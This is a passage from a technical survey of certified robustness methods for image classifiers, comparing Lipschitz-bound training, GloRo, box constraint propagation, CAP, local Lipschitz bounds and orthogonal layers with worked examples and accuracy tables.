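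The bound on how far a margin can fall is the same for every input. With the ellipsoid, it depends on the two classes but not on the image, so an image where the network's output changes slowly gets the same penalty as one where it changes quickly.

### Can networks with a small product represent the right functions?

Training can shrink the product of the layer norms, but only by restricting the weights. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018), in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples*, argue that this restriction excludes even simple functions. Their example is the absolute value |x|, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. A ReLU network can compute it as ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), but the product of its two layer norms is 2.

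They prove that, for the ℓ∞ norm, no ReLU network can represent |x| with a layer product below 2. Their proof adds the total change in a function's slope along a line to the size of the slope at each end. For |x|, the slope changes by 2, from −1 to 1, and has size 1 at each end, so the sum is 4. A ReLU network with layer product k can reach a sum of at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. Every further bend adds to the sum. Although the sine function is never steeper than 1, approximating it ever more closely over the whole line requires a layer product that grows without bound.

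Huster and colleagues extend the result to ℓ2 with an inequality between matrix norms that does not hold in general. For instance, a matrix with a single column (1, 1) has an ℓ∞ norm of 1 but a spectral norm of 1.41. In *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018) give a separate proof for ℓ2 that a ReLU network must be linear if every layer has a spectral norm of at most 1 and the network's gradient has norm 1 almost everywhere. Such a network cannot compute |x|, because a ReLU that is off discards part of the gradient and no other layer can make up for the loss. A later section covers their remedy, an activation function that sorts its inputs.

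The limits are stricter for ℓ∞. *Rethinking Lipschitz Neural Networks and Certified Robustness* (Zhang, Jiang et al., 2022) considers the task of classifying vectors of d zeros and ones by whether they contain at least one 1. A function with Lipschitz constant 1 can classify all of these inputs with a certified radius of ½. A network built from norm-limited layers and elementwise activation functions cannot guarantee a radius above 1/(2d) on the whole set, which is about 0.0006 for an MNIST image with d = 784 pixels. Lipschitz bounds of this kind are therefore mainly useful for ℓ2.

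Huster and colleagues' experiments fit their theory. They trained a two-layer MNIST network with a penalty on the layer product. A larger penalty at first increased the certified radii, but after a point it only made the network less accurate. The same happened on the training images, so the problem was a poor fit to the data rather than poor generalisation. Adding layers helped little.

They do not conclude that small Lipschitz constants are themselves the problem. They show that if images of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with a Lipschitz constant of 2/c classifies every image correctly under all perturbations smaller than c/2. On CIFAR-10, 95% of images are at least an ℓ2 distance of 4.58 from the nearest image of another class, which would allow a radius of 2.29, about sixteen times the usual 36/255. However, they expect the function in their proof to do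 poorly on new images.

*Limitations of Piecewise Linearity for Efficient Robustness Certification* (Leino, 2023) proves a stronger result in favour of Lipschitz bounds. For every decision boundary that a Lipschitz function can produce, there is a Lipschitz function with the same boundary for which the margin test certifies exactly the robust inputs. The signed distance to the boundary, which Béthune and colleagues also analyse, is such a function, because its Lipschitz constant is 1 and its absolute value is the distance an attacker has to cover. Perfect certified accuracy is therefore possible on any data whose classes are more than 2ε apart. Using a single global constant need not make the bound loose if training can find the right function.

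Leino cautions that ReLU networks cannot represent this function exactly. They are piecewise linear, so the border of the certified region consists of flat pieces, while the true border of the robust region, where points are exactly ε from the decision boundary, curves around corners. For example, the function max(x₁, x₂) has its decision boundary where it equals zero, and its Lipschitz constant is 1, which the layer product can give exactly. The point (0.8ε, 0.8ε) is 1.13ε from the boundary and therefore robust, but the function's value there is only 0.8ε, so the certification test fails.

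The problem grows with the number of dimensions. Leino considers a corner where d perpendicular flat pieces meet, and the cube of width ε on its outer side. Every point inside this cube fails the test. When d = 2, 79% of these points are within ε of the corner. When d = 10, only 0.25% are, so nearly all the points that fail are robust.

More neurons can approximate the curve. In a two-dimensional experiment, two hidden neurons were enough to draw an ideal boundary, but Leino needed 200 to certify nearly all the points. The smaller networks tended to flatten the corner, which moves the boundary away from its best position. This suggests that the limitation may lower clean accuracy as well as leave some robust inputs uncertified. A two-dimensional example can't show how many extra neurons an image classifier would need. Unlike Huster and colleagues' objection, this one applies even if L is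 exact.

### GloRo: an extra class for inputs without a proof

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, had already put the global constant to a practical test. Their networks, called GloRo Nets, have one additional output, written ⊥, which means "not certified". If the network predicts class i, the logit of ⊥ is the highest value that any rival could reach relative to class i:

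z_⊥ = max over j ≠ i of (z_j + ε × K_ij)

Here K_ij is an upper limit on the Lipschitz constant of the margin between i and j. If K_ij is computed with the layer product, ε × K_ij equals the fall in the margin that the ellipsoid allows, ρ‖w_i − w_j‖. A simpler version adds separate Lipschitz limits for the two logits. In the example with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1), this version allows a fall of 3.41, which is more than even the sphere allows. The prediction is certified if ⊥ does not have the highest logit. Otherwise the network can decline to answer.

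Training uses ordinary cross-entropy with ⊥ as one more wrong class. An input therefore has a low loss only if the network classifies it correctly and can certify it. Lipschitz-margin training instead raises all the wrong logits. Leino and colleagues note that their method avoids penalising logits whose boundaries are far from the input.

The difference can be large when there are many classes. Suppose there are 200 classes, the margin over each of the 199 wrong ones is 5, and the bound allows each margin to fall by 2.5. Every worst-case margin is then 2.5, so the input is certified. Its ordinary loss is 0.85. GloRo adds a single term to the sum inside the logarithm and gives 0.88, while Lipschitz-margin training multiplies all 199 terms by about 12 and gives 2.85. GloRo's loss is no longer an upper bound on the worst cross-entropy in the perturbation set, but any input that is misclassified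 or uncertified still has a loss of at least ln 2, or 0.69.

Leino and colleagues got better results from a loss that combines ordinary cross-entropy with a weighted penalty on the difference between the network's outputs with and without ⊥. After training, they run power iteration to convergence once and store the result. Certifying the entire CIFAR-10 test set then takes 0.4 seconds. The approach is still in use. *Neural Network Verification for Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding* (2026), for example, applies it to networks that encode data for transmission.

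GloRo's certified accuracy was higher than that of several methods with tighter, input-dependent bounds, which a later section takes up. Its networks had global bounds several orders of magnitude smaller than those of ordinary networks, but the slack did not vanish. Leino and colleagues compared the bound with the steepest slopes that a search could find:

| Dataset | Global bound | Steepest slope found anywhere | Average steepest slope found near a test image |
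|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.3 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 15.8 | 11.0 | 3.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12.5 | 5.9 | 0.8 |

On CIFAR-10, they calculate that replacing 15.8 with 11.0 would raise certified accuracy from 58% to 64%. Even an exact global constant would leave the gap between 11.0 and 3.7, because these networks are steeper elsewhere than around most test images. Only a bound that depends on the input can remove that gap without changing the network.

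## Cutting the ellipsoid with a box: box constraint propagation

With the ellipsoidal bound, the largest allowed fall in a margin depends on the two classes but not on the image. Lee and colleagues make it depend on the image by adding a lower and an upper limit for every neuron, which take little compute. Their method, box constraint propagation (BCP), carries both a ball and a box through the network. In the second-to-last layer, it keeps only the points that lie in both. The last layer maps these points to the outer bound, which is the ellipsoid with pieces cut off by the box. A separate Lipschitz constant for the neighbourhood of each image would serve the same purpose, but in 2020 Lee and colleagues considered that too slow for training anything larger than a two-layer network.

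### Carrying the ball and the box through the layers

At the input, the ball is the ℓ2 perturbation set, with radius ε. The box has half-width ε in every pixel, so it is the smallest box that contains the ball. From there the ball grows as it does in the ellipsoidal bound, and the box never makes it smaller.

The ball does make the box smaller. At each linear layer, BCP computes two boxes for the layer's outputs. Suppose the ball before the layer has radius ρ and the box has half-widths r_k. If w_i is the row of weights for neuron i, then

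- from the ball, the neuron can move at most ρ × ‖w_i‖ from its clean value;
- from the box, it can move at most Σ_k |w_ik| × r_k from the value at the box's midpoint, which is the ordinary interval rule.

Each neuron's true values satisfy both boxes' limits, so BCP keeps the intersection of the boxes. For each neuron, it takes the smaller of the two upper limits and the larger of the two lower limits. The formula printed in the paper mistakenly takes the larger upper limit and the smaller lower limit, which gives a box containing both. That box would be sound but never tighter than plain interval bounds. Huang and colleagues give the correct formula in their appendix.

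Which box is narrower depends on the layer. At the first linear layer, the box computed from the ball is always narrower. For a neuron with weights (3, 4), the output can change by up to 5ε within a ball of radius ε, and by up to 3ε + 4ε = 7ε within the enclosing box. Later in the network, the box may have become narrow in some coordinates. If the ball has grown to a radius of 2 and the box has half-widths of 0.3 and 1, the output of a neuron with the same weights can change by up to 10 within the ball and 4.9 within the box.

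*Supplementary Material for Lipschitz-Certifiable Training with a Tight Outer Bound* (Lee, Lee and Park, 2020) traces the slack in the global Lipschitz bound to two sources, and the box reduces both. One source is that a linear layer stretches most directions by less than its spectral norm. For example, the layer with rows (2, 0) and (1, 1) turns a ball of radius 1 into an ellipse, which the Lipschitz bound encloses in a ball of radius 2.288. The box around the ellipse has half-widths of 2 and 1.41, so it cuts off parts of the larger ball that lie outside the ellipse.

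The other source is the ReLU, whose outputs are never negative even though the ball around them extends below zero. The interval rule removes this part by replacing negative limits with zero. A neuron whose upper limit is negative before the ReLU therefore has zero width in the box and cannot contribute to the fall in the margin. Different images switch off different neurons, so the bound adapts to the image.

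BCP also works for residual networks, in which a layer adds the outputs of two branches. It carries a ball and a box through each branch, then adds the two centres and the two sets of radii.

### Finding the worst point

As in the ellipsoidal bound, the margin over a wrong class j is c·h plus a constant, where c = w_y − w_j and h is the output of the penultimate layer. BCP has to find the point in both the ball and the box where c·h is smallest. A general-purpose optimiser would be too slow to run for every image and every wrong class at each training step, so Lee and colleagues wrote a simple solver for this problem.

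The solver starts at the ball's worst point, which lies at a distance ρ from the clean output in the direction opposite to c. It then checks every coordinate against the box and moves any that are outside to the nearest limit. This brings the point inside the ball and leaves some of the radius unused. The solver uses it up by multiplying the displacements of the remaining coordinates by a common factor η:

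η = √(ρ² − squared length of the clamped displacements) / length of the remaining displacements

The point is now back on the sphere. If the larger displacements have pushed other coordinates out of the box, the solver repeats both steps.

The two-neuron example from the ellipsoidal bound had c = (1, −1) and a ball of radius 1. Suppose the box has half-widths of 0.3 and 1 around the clean output. The ball's worst point is a displacement of (−0.707, 0.707), whose first coordinate is outside the box, so the solver sets that coordinate to −0.3. The second coordinate can then grow to √(1 − 0.09) = 0.954, which is inside the box, so the solver stops after one round.

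| Constraint | Worst displacement | Largest fall in the margin | Worst margin if the clean margin is 1.27 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ball alone | (−0.707, 0.707) | 1.414 | −0.144 |
| Box alone | (−0.3, 1) | 1.3 | −0.03 |
| Ball and box | (−0.3, 0.954) | 1.254 | 0.016 |

Only the bound over the intersection certifies this input. Taking the better of the separate ball and box bounds would fail, because the worst point of each set lies outside the other.

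If the second half-width were 0.9 instead of 1, the solver would need another round to reduce 0.954 to 0.9. It would then have no free coordinate left to enlarge, so the answer would be the corner of the box, with a fall of 1.2.

At the true minimum, each coordinate has moved against c by λ|c_i|, or as far as the box allows if that is less. The value of λ is the same for all coordinates, and it is the largest that keeps the point inside the ball. The procedure finds this point because clamping a coordinate frees some of the radius, so rescaling can only increase λ, and a coordinate that has hit its limit stays there. Every round therefore clamps at least one new coordinate, and the solver finishes within as many rounds as there are coordinates.

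Because λ is the only unknown, the problem reduces to a one-dimensional search, as a public reviewer of Lee and colleagues' paper pointed out. The problem also arose earlier in linear programming, where *Path Finding I* (2013) describes a similar method that fixes only the coordinate that most exceeds its limit, then repeats. It also shows how to solve the problem in nearly linear time.

The solver often stops early during training. Lee and colleagues allowed ten rounds on MNIST but only one on CIFAR-10, where they found it sufficient, and one on Tiny ImageNet, where they lacked the memory for more. Stopping early is safe because the point after any complete round is the worst one under the ball and the box limits applied so far, and leaving out the other limits can only overestimate the fall. In the example with a half-width of 0.9, a single round gives 1.254 instead of 1.2. For the final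 certification, Lee and colleagues ran the solver until it converged.

### How much the box tightens the bound

In a real network, the box has no effect unless it is very narrow. The last hidden layer of the smaller CIFAR-10 networks has 512 neurons, so if all entries of c are about the same size, the ball's worst point moves each neuron by ρ/√512, or about 4% of the radius. A box limit matters only if it is closer than that to the neuron's clean value. ReLUs provide many such limits, because a neuron whose clean output is zero cannot go any lower.

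To measure the tightening, Lee and colleagues averaged the largest allowed fall in the margin over all ordered pairs of classes, with and without the box. Without the box, this average is the same for every image. Averaged over images, the box reduced it by 55.4% on MNIST, 45.8% on CIFAR-10 and 25.3% on Tiny ImageNet. If the box stopped some neurons completely and left the others free, the CIFAR-10 reduction would mean the stopped neurons accounted for about 71% of the squared length of c.

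These percentages are measured against the whole fall that the bound allows. That includes the true fall, which no sound bound can remove, so the box must remove a larger share of the slack. The average also weights all pairs of classes equally, although the proof for an image usually depends on one or two close rival classes.

One reviewer called this evaluation problematic because removing the box from a network trained with it necessarily loosens the bound. The reviewer asked instead for a comparison with interval bounds under ℓ2 perturbations. The objection is partly justified, since training with the box puts less pressure on the network to shrink its ball. The effect appears in the supplement, where networks trained with the box had a Lipschitz constant, up to the second-to-last layer, 17.2% larger than those trained without it. The percentages therefore exaggerate how much tighter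 BCP's bound is than the ellipsoidal bound on a network trained for the ellipsoid.

Lee and colleagues consider the larger constant a benefit because it leaves the network more capacity. That claim needs evidence from the accuracy of trained networks.

### Accuracy and training time in 2020

The strongest competitor in the paper is CAP (convex outer adversarial polytope), a linear relaxation. Wong, Schmidt and colleagues (2018) developed it in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses* by extending Wong and Kolter's earlier method to larger networks and to layers with skip connections.

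CAP works backwards from the margin to the pixels. It passes through each linear layer exactly, by multiplying with the transposed weights. Each ReLU step requires the lower limit l and upper limit u of the neuron's input. CAP keeps the coefficient of a neuron that is on over the whole perturbation set and sets the coefficient to zero if the neuron is always off. If the neuron can be in either state, CAP multiplies the coefficient by u/(u − l) and adds a correction that keeps the bound sound. The result is a linear function of the pixels, which can fall by at most ε times the length of its coefficient vector over an ℓ2 ball of radius ε.

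CAP thus loses precision only at ReLUs that can be in either state, whereas the layer product also loses it between linear layers. But CAP needs limits for every hidden neuron, and in the worst case the computation grows with the square of the number of neurons. For ℓ∞ perturbations, Wong and colleagues reduced this to linear growth during training by estimating the bound with random projections.

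The table below gives the results Lee and colleagues published in 2020. Each result comes from using the same method to train and certify the network. The cells show clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy at the standard ℓ2 radii. The names 4C3F, 6C2F and 8C2F give the number of convolutional (C) and fully connected (F) layers.

| Network | BCP | CAP | Lipschitz-margin training | IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
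| MNIST, 4C3F | 92.41% / 47.95% | 88.39% / 43.95% | 86.48% / 40.55% | not in the table |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | 63.88% / 49.58% | 60.14% / 50.29% | 56.49% / 37.20% | 34.50% / 24.39% |
| CIFAR-10, 6C2F | 65.72% / 51.30% | 60.10% / 50.87% | 63.05% / 38.11% | 32.96% / 23.42% |
| CIFAR-10, wide residual network | 64.79% / 50.33% | 60.70% / 51.63% | 61.33% / 33.35% | not in the table |
| Tiny ImageNet, 8C2F | 28.76% / 20.08% | did not scale | constant model | constant model |

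Compared with Lipschitz-margin training, BCP raised certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 12 to 17 percentage points and clean accuracy by 3 to 7 points. Compared with CAP, it raised clean accuracy by 4 to 6 points and left certified accuracy almost unchanged. BCP was the only one of the four methods to train a useful network on Tiny ImageNet.

IBP does badly here because it has to replace the ℓ2 ball with a box at the first step. For a CIFAR-10 image, the corners of that box are about 55 times as far from the image as the largest allowed perturbation. Much of the training penalty therefore comes from inputs outside the ball. Bounding the final margins with a linear relaxation helps considerably. Huang and colleagues trained the 6C2F network with CROWN-IBP under ℓ2 and reached 53.7% clean and 41.9% certified accuracy.

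BCP trained at least 12 times as fast as CAP. An epoch on the CIFAR-10 6C2F network took 56.5 seconds with BCP and 1,369 with CAP, a 24-fold difference. On the wide residual network, BCP took 89.5 seconds on one graphics card and CAP took 1,121 on two. BCP needs about six times as many operations as ordinary training, according to the supplement's count. The measured times roughly match this, at 53 seconds per epoch for BCP and 8 for ordinary training on the 4C3F network.

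The difference is even larger after training. Leino and colleagues later certified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in 5.8 seconds with BCP and 2,516 seconds with CAP.

### Under ℓ∞ perturbations

For ℓ∞ perturbations, the exact perturbation set is the box instead of the ball. The ball has to enclose the box, so its radius is √N × ε for an image with N pixel values. At the first linear layer, the interval rule always gives a box at least as narrow as the one from the ball. The ball can tighten the bounds only at later layers, if the interval widths grow faster than the product of the spectral norms.

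The measured difference between BCP and IBP is small. The supplement reports nine training runs of each on CIFAR-10, with the 4C3F network and an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The median BCP network had 36.50% clean and 24.20% certified accuracy, and the median IBP network had 35.81% and 23.68%. Certified accuracy ranged from 22.01% to 25.45% for BCP and from 21.18% to 26.68% for IBP, so the network with the highest certified accuracy was trained with IBP.

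CAP reached only 19.00% clean and 16.06% certified accuracy at this radius, on a slightly different network that its developers trained. Under the ℓ2 norm, CAP certified more than twice as many inputs as IBP, so the ranking of the methods depends on the norm.

### How much of the gain comes from the tighter bound

The best evidence for the box is an experiment in the supplement that trains the 4C3F network on CIFAR-10 with and without it. To compare the methods at more than one point each, Lee and colleagues trained networks at seven radii between 30/255 and 42/255 and certified all of them at 36/255. A smaller training radius gave higher clean accuracy. Networks trained with the box had better combinations of clean and certified accuracy than those trained without it or with Lipschitz-margin training.

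This comparison controls for much more than the main table does. It supports only the conclusion that adding a box to a Lipschitz bound improves both accuracies for ReLU networks of this kind under ℓ2. It doesn't show that a tighter bound always trains a better network, and the results for CAP are hard to reconcile with that claim.

On the 6C2F network, CAP certified 12.8 points more inputs than Lipschitz-margin training, but its clean accuracy was 3.0 points lower. On the wide residual network, it certified 18.3 points more, again with slightly lower clean accuracy. Less slack therefore did not lead to higher clean accuracy in these comparisons. This may be partly because the networks sit at different points on the trade-off between clean and certified accuracy. Lipschitz-margin training might have had to give up much of its clean accuracy to certify as many inputs as CAP, but the table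 does not show how much.

The comparison between CAP and BCP is no easier to explain by tightness. Lee and colleagues did not apply the two bounds to the same network, so their results cannot show which is tighter in general. Adversarial accuracy gives a rough idea of the slack on each method's own network, because it limits how many robust inputs the method failed to certify:

| Method, CIFAR-10 6C2F | Adversarial accuracy | Certified accuracy | Gap |
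|---|---|---|---|
| CAP | 56.20% | 50.87% | 5.33 |
| IBP | 31.08% | 23.42% | 7.66 |
| BCP | 60.78% | 51.30% | 9.48 |
| Lipschitz-margin training | 58.32% | 38.11% | 20.21 |

CAP has the smallest gap but lower clean accuracy than both Lipschitz methods. IBP's gap is also smaller than BCP's, but its network is far worse. A small gap can mean that training has made the network easy to bound but limited what it could learn. The network from Lipschitz-margin training withstood the attack on more images than CAP's network did, so it may well be more robust, even though much less of its robustness could be proved with its bound.

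The methods in the main table also use different verifiers, each certifying its network with its own bound. In an extreme example of what a stronger verifier can prove, Huang and colleagues trained a 4C3F network on adversarial examples, with a penalty on ReLUs that change state, and certified it with α,β-CROWN. The network reached 57.4% clean and 51.1% certified accuracy. Its certified accuracy was higher than BCP's on the same architecture, although its training used no outer bound on the margins. Verification took about 150 hours on a GPU.

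The training settings also differed. Lee and colleagues tuned BCP with a grid search but used networks that CAP's developers had already trained for the CAP results. A reviewer called BCP's improvement over CAP marginal, which is fair for certified accuracy on CIFAR-10. CAP was ahead by 0.71 points on the 4C3F network and 1.30 on the wide residual network, and BCP was ahead by 0.43 on 6C2F.

Differences of this size are close to the variation between published results for the same method. Huang and colleagues list 50.0% certified accuracy for BCP on the 4C3F network, compared with 49.58% in the original paper. The code page of Lee, Lee and Park gives 48.20% for MNIST, compared with 47.95% in their paper.

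BCP's higher clean accuracy seems better supported. The supplement includes 4C3F networks trained on the certified loss alone after a short warm-up. They averaged 66.13% clean and 49.72% certified accuracy, about six points higher and half a point lower than CAP, respectively, so mixing the clean and certified losses cannot explain the gain in clean accuracy. Keeping half the weight on the clean loss until the end raised clean accuracy to about 70% and lowered certified accuracy to between 42% and 43%.

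CAP's networks also depended more on their training radius. When Lee and colleagues certified the CIFAR-10 networks at larger radii, CAP's certified accuracy dropped sharply, while BCP's declined slowly and almost linearly. They argue that results over a range of radii are more informative about a network than its score at one radius. The reviewers finally agreed on a weak acceptance because of the paper's results under ℓ2, according to the meta-review.

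A year later, GloRo showed that a network could do better without the box, using only the global Lipschitz bound, which is looser than BCP's on any fixed network. Leino and colleagues report the figures for BCP and for GloRo with MinMax activations, which sort pairs of values instead of setting negative ones to zero. Huang and colleagues report those for GloRo with ReLUs. Each cell gives clean accuracy, then certified accuracy.

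| Dataset | BCP, ReLU | GloRo, ReLU | GloRo, MinMax |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 1.58 | 92.4% / 47.9% | 92.9% / 50.1% | 97.0% / 62.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 36/255 | 65.7% / 51.3% | 70.7% / 49.3% | 77.0% / 58.4% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 36/255 | 28.8% / 20.1% | 31.3% / 13.2% | 35.5% / 22.4% |

When both methods use ReLUs, neither GloRo nor BCP is consistently better. On CIFAR-10, GloRo has 5 points more clean accuracy and 2 points less certified accuracy. On Tiny ImageNet, BCP has about 7 points more certified accuracy, although the GloRo network there was smaller. With MinMax activations, GloRo has higher clean and certified accuracy on all three datasets. GloRo, which never used the box, gained 9.1 points of certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from the change of activation function.

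GloRo's results on Tiny ImageNet also show that training with a global bound doesn't always produce a constant model on that dataset. GloRo uses a milder loss than Lipschitz-margin training, so the 2020 collapse to a constant model probably came from the loss and the loose bound together.

Leino and colleagues also prove that local information is not necessary in principle. If a network's local Lipschitz constants certify every input in a finite set, there is another classifier that makes the same predictions on that set and has a global Lipschitz constant that certifies them all. However, training may not find this classifier.

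GloRo also took less time and memory to train. On Tiny ImageNet, an epoch took 40 seconds, compared with 799 for BCP, and training used 10 megabytes of memory per image instead of 715. GloRo needed about eight times as many epochs but still trained in about 9 hours, compared with nearly 23 for BCP.

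## Smaller Lipschitz estimates: local bounds and norm-preserving layers

BCP cuts pieces off the ball but does not change its radius, which still comes from the global product of the layer norms. Two methods shrink the ball itself. One computes a separate Lipschitz bound for the neighbourhood of each image. The other builds the network from layers whose norms have a product close or equal to the network's true Lipschitz constant.

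### Deleting neurons that cannot change

Huang and colleagues use BCP's box limits to find the ReLUs that stay off throughout an image's perturbation set. For each one, they delete the row of weights that computes the neuron and the column that carries its output to the next layer. The local bound is the product of the spectral norms of what remains:

L(x) = ‖W₁′‖ × ‖W₂′‖ × … × ‖W_K′‖

The local bound never exceeds the global bound. Adding a row r back to a matrix A increases the squared length of Au by the nonnegative amount (r·u)² for every vector u, so the spectral norm cannot fall. The same argument applied to the transpose covers columns. Each factor in the local product is therefore at most the corresponding factor in the global product.

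A neuron that is always on is also predictable, because its ReLU passes its input on unchanged. If every neuron were always on, the weight matrices on either side could be multiplied together, which would remove the slack from misaligned directions. But most networks also contain neurons that can switch on or off. Huang and colleagues found that the bound for this mixed case needs a separate term for each combination of neuron types. The sum of these terms can be larger than the global bound, so their method deletes only neurons whose output is constant.

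An ordinary ReLU is constant only for negative inputs. To create more constant neurons, Huang and colleagues clip each ReLU at an upper threshold θ, learned separately for each neuron. A neuron whose input has a lower bound above θ always outputs θ. They clip MaxMin, the activation that sorts pairs of values, similarly, with an upper threshold for the larger output and a lower threshold for the smaller one.

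They also propose a sparsity loss, which for a neuron with limits l and u is max(0, u) + max(0, θ − l). The first term pushes the neuron towards being always off, and the second pushes it towards being always clipped. They did not need this loss on MNIST or CIFAR-10. On Tiny ImageNet, giving the loss a small weight raised certified accuracy from 19.9% to 20.7%. A weight ten times as large lowered certified accuracy to 19.8% and reduced clean accuracy by 1.7 points.

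The worked example has three layers. The first two multiply the three coordinates by 3, 2 and 1, and the last adds the results. Every threshold is 1, the input is (1, −1, 0), and the radius is 0.1.

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First weights | 2.7 to 3.3 | −2.2 to −1.8 | −0.1 to 0.1 |
| Clipped ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Second weights | 3 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |
| Clipped ReLU | 1 | 0 | 0 to 0.1 |

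The global bound is 3 × 3 × √3, or 15.6, so it allows the output to move by 1.56. Only the third neuron varies, and its weight is 1 in every layer, so the local bound is 1 and allows a move of 0.1, which is exactly how far the output can move. Most of the improvement comes from clipping. With ordinary ReLUs, the first neuron would also vary, and the local bound would be 3 × 3 × √2, or 12.7. The example is also unusually favourable because its first two layers don't mix the neurons.

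### Testing with the local bound and training with it

Huang and colleagues applied the local bound to a 6C2F network already trained with BCP on CIFAR-10, and certified accuracy rose only from 51.3% to 51.8%. When they also used the local bound during training, certified accuracy reached 54.3% and clean accuracy rose from 65.7% to 70.7%.

The Lipschitz bounds of the two networks explain the difference. On BCP's network, the global bound was 11.35 and the average local bound was 11.08, or 2% lower. On the network trained with the local bound, the global bound was 7.89 and the average local bound was 6.68, or 15% lower. The network trained with the local bound also had more varying ReLUs than BCP's. Huang and colleagues infer that training had fixed the neurons that contributed most to the norms and left the others free to help with classification.

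The new network still needs the local bound for the final proof. With its global bound alone, it certifies 51.0% of the test images, about as many as BCP's network. Its higher clean accuracy does not depend on the bound used for certification.

The 54.3% is the best of three runs, which averaged 54.0%. Huang and colleagues trained for 800 epochs, while the BCP settings they list use 200. They also trained at a radius 10% larger than the one they tested. Some of the gain may therefore come from the training schedule.

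They combined the local bound with both the GloRo loss and the BCP loss. Each cell below gives clean and certified accuracy, first for the original method and then with the local bound, all for ReLU networks:

| Dataset and network | GloRo loss | BCP loss |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4C3F | 92.9 / 50.1 → 96.3 / 55.8 | 92.4 / 47.9 → 93.0 / 48.7 |
| CIFAR-10, 4C3F | 73.2 / 49.0 → 75.7 / 49.7 | 64.4 / 50.0 → 70.1 / 53.5 |
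| CIFAR-10, 6C2F | 70.7 / 49.3 → 76.4 / 51.3 | 65.7 / 51.3 → 70.7 / 54.3 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 31.3 / 13.2 → 37.4 / 13.2 | 28.7 / 20.0 → 30.8 / 20.7 |

Both accuracies rose in every pair except GloRo on Tiny ImageNet, where certified accuracy stayed at 13.2%. In that pair, the original network has seven convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, while the new one has eight and two, so the bound may not account for all of the 6.1-point gain in clean accuracy. The other GloRo pairs don't isolate the effect of the local norms either, because Huang and colleagues keep BCP's box constraint when they compute the margins.

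With MaxMin activations, the gains on CIFAR-10 were smaller. GloRo's 6C2F network had 77.0% clean and 58.4% certified accuracy, and the network with the local bound and the BCP loss had 77.4% and 60.7%.

The main cost is power iteration, which now has to run for every image and layer. An epoch on the 6C2F network took 69.8 seconds, compared with 26.0 for BCP and 6.5 for GloRo. Running too few iterations saves time but can ruin the result:

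| Starting vector | Iterations per step | Clean | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 76.7% | 0.5% |
| Random | 5 | 73.7% | 46.0% |
| Random | 10 | 72.0% | 51.6% |
| Saved from the previous epoch | 2 | 70.7% | 54.3% |

Two power iterations from a random start greatly underestimate the norms. The training penalty is then too small to constrain the true norms much, so clean accuracy is high. The final certification runs power iteration until it converges, which gives the true norms, and with these it can certify almost no inputs.

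Convergence took 137 iterations on average for the second-to-last layer. Huang and colleagues save time by skipping images that the global bound already certifies and those on which an attack has succeeded. On the 6C2F network, this leaves 13.8% of the test set to check. For the smaller 4C3F network, they report that verifying the entire test set took seven minutes.

### Layers that preserve length

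The local bound still multiplies norms, so it has slack when one layer's direction of greatest stretch does not match the next layer's. This slack disappears if every layer stretches all directions equally. An orthogonal matrix, where WᵀW is the identity, leaves the length of every vector unchanged. For example, the matrix with rows (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6) only rotates vectors. A sequence of such layers has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, which equals the product of their norms.

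The activation has to preserve length too. A ReLU shortens (−3, 2) to (0, 2), while MaxMin only sorts the values, giving (2, −3), which has the same length. A network with MaxMin can also compute |x|, which no ReLU network can do if each layer has a spectral norm of at most 1. The first layer computes x/√2 and −x/√2, MaxMin sorts them into |x|/√2 and −|x|/√2, and the last layer subtracts the second from the first and divides by √2. Both layers have norm 1, and the result is |x|.

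If every hidden layer is a square orthogonal matrix and no pair of neurons changes order within the perturbation set, the hidden layers together act as a single orthogonal matrix plus a constant. They map the input ball exactly onto a ball of the same radius, so the ellipsoidal bound on each margin is tight. The bound is loose when pairs change order or layers change the number of neurons, but misalignment between layers no longer adds a factor that grows with depth.

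Brau and colleagues group the ways of building such networks by where they impose the constraint. The oldest approach penalises the difference between WᵀW and the identity, which makes the weights only approximately orthogonal. A second group trains unconstrained parameters and converts them into an orthogonal matrix with a formula. A third changes the optimiser so that every training step keeps the matrix orthogonal.

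BRONet belongs to the second group. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, compute each weight matrix from a smaller unconstrained matrix V:

W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

This is a reflection that reverses the part of a vector in the span of V's columns and keeps the rest, so the vector's length stays the same. For example, if V has the single column (1, 1), the vector (3, 1) becomes (−1, −3). Making each small filter orthogonal is not enough for a convolution to preserve length, so BRONet applies the formula separately to each spatial frequency of the image.

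Some earlier constructions only approximate an orthogonal matrix, using a truncated series or an iterative algorithm. Lai and colleagues found that one of them, LOT, produced a non-orthogonal layer with a common weight initialisation, even in 64-bit arithmetic. If such a layer stretches some vectors, a certificate that assumes a Lipschitz constant of 1 is invalid. BRONet's formula gives an orthogonal matrix that is exact apart from rounding.

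*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026), which belongs to the third group, multiplies each weight matrix by a small rotation at every training step. It approximates the rotation with a few terms of a series, which is accurate because the steps are small. Once per epoch, it replaces each weight matrix with the nearest orthogonal matrix to remove the accumulated error.

LipNeXt replaces ordinary convolutions with one-pixel shifts of some channels and orthogonal matrices that mix the channels. It uses shifts because, as Hu and colleagues prove, a single-channel convolution with wrap-around edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter only shifts the image and possibly flips its sign. These operations are stable enough to train in 16-bit arithmetic, which makes very large networks practical. However, Brau and colleagues caution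 that the Lipschitz constant then depends on the arithmetic of the whole training pipeline.

### What the constraint rules out

A square layer that preserves length can neither amplify a small but important difference between two images nor discard an irrelevant one. The network has to remove irrelevant variation by folding its input with the activations, by pooling, or in the final layer.

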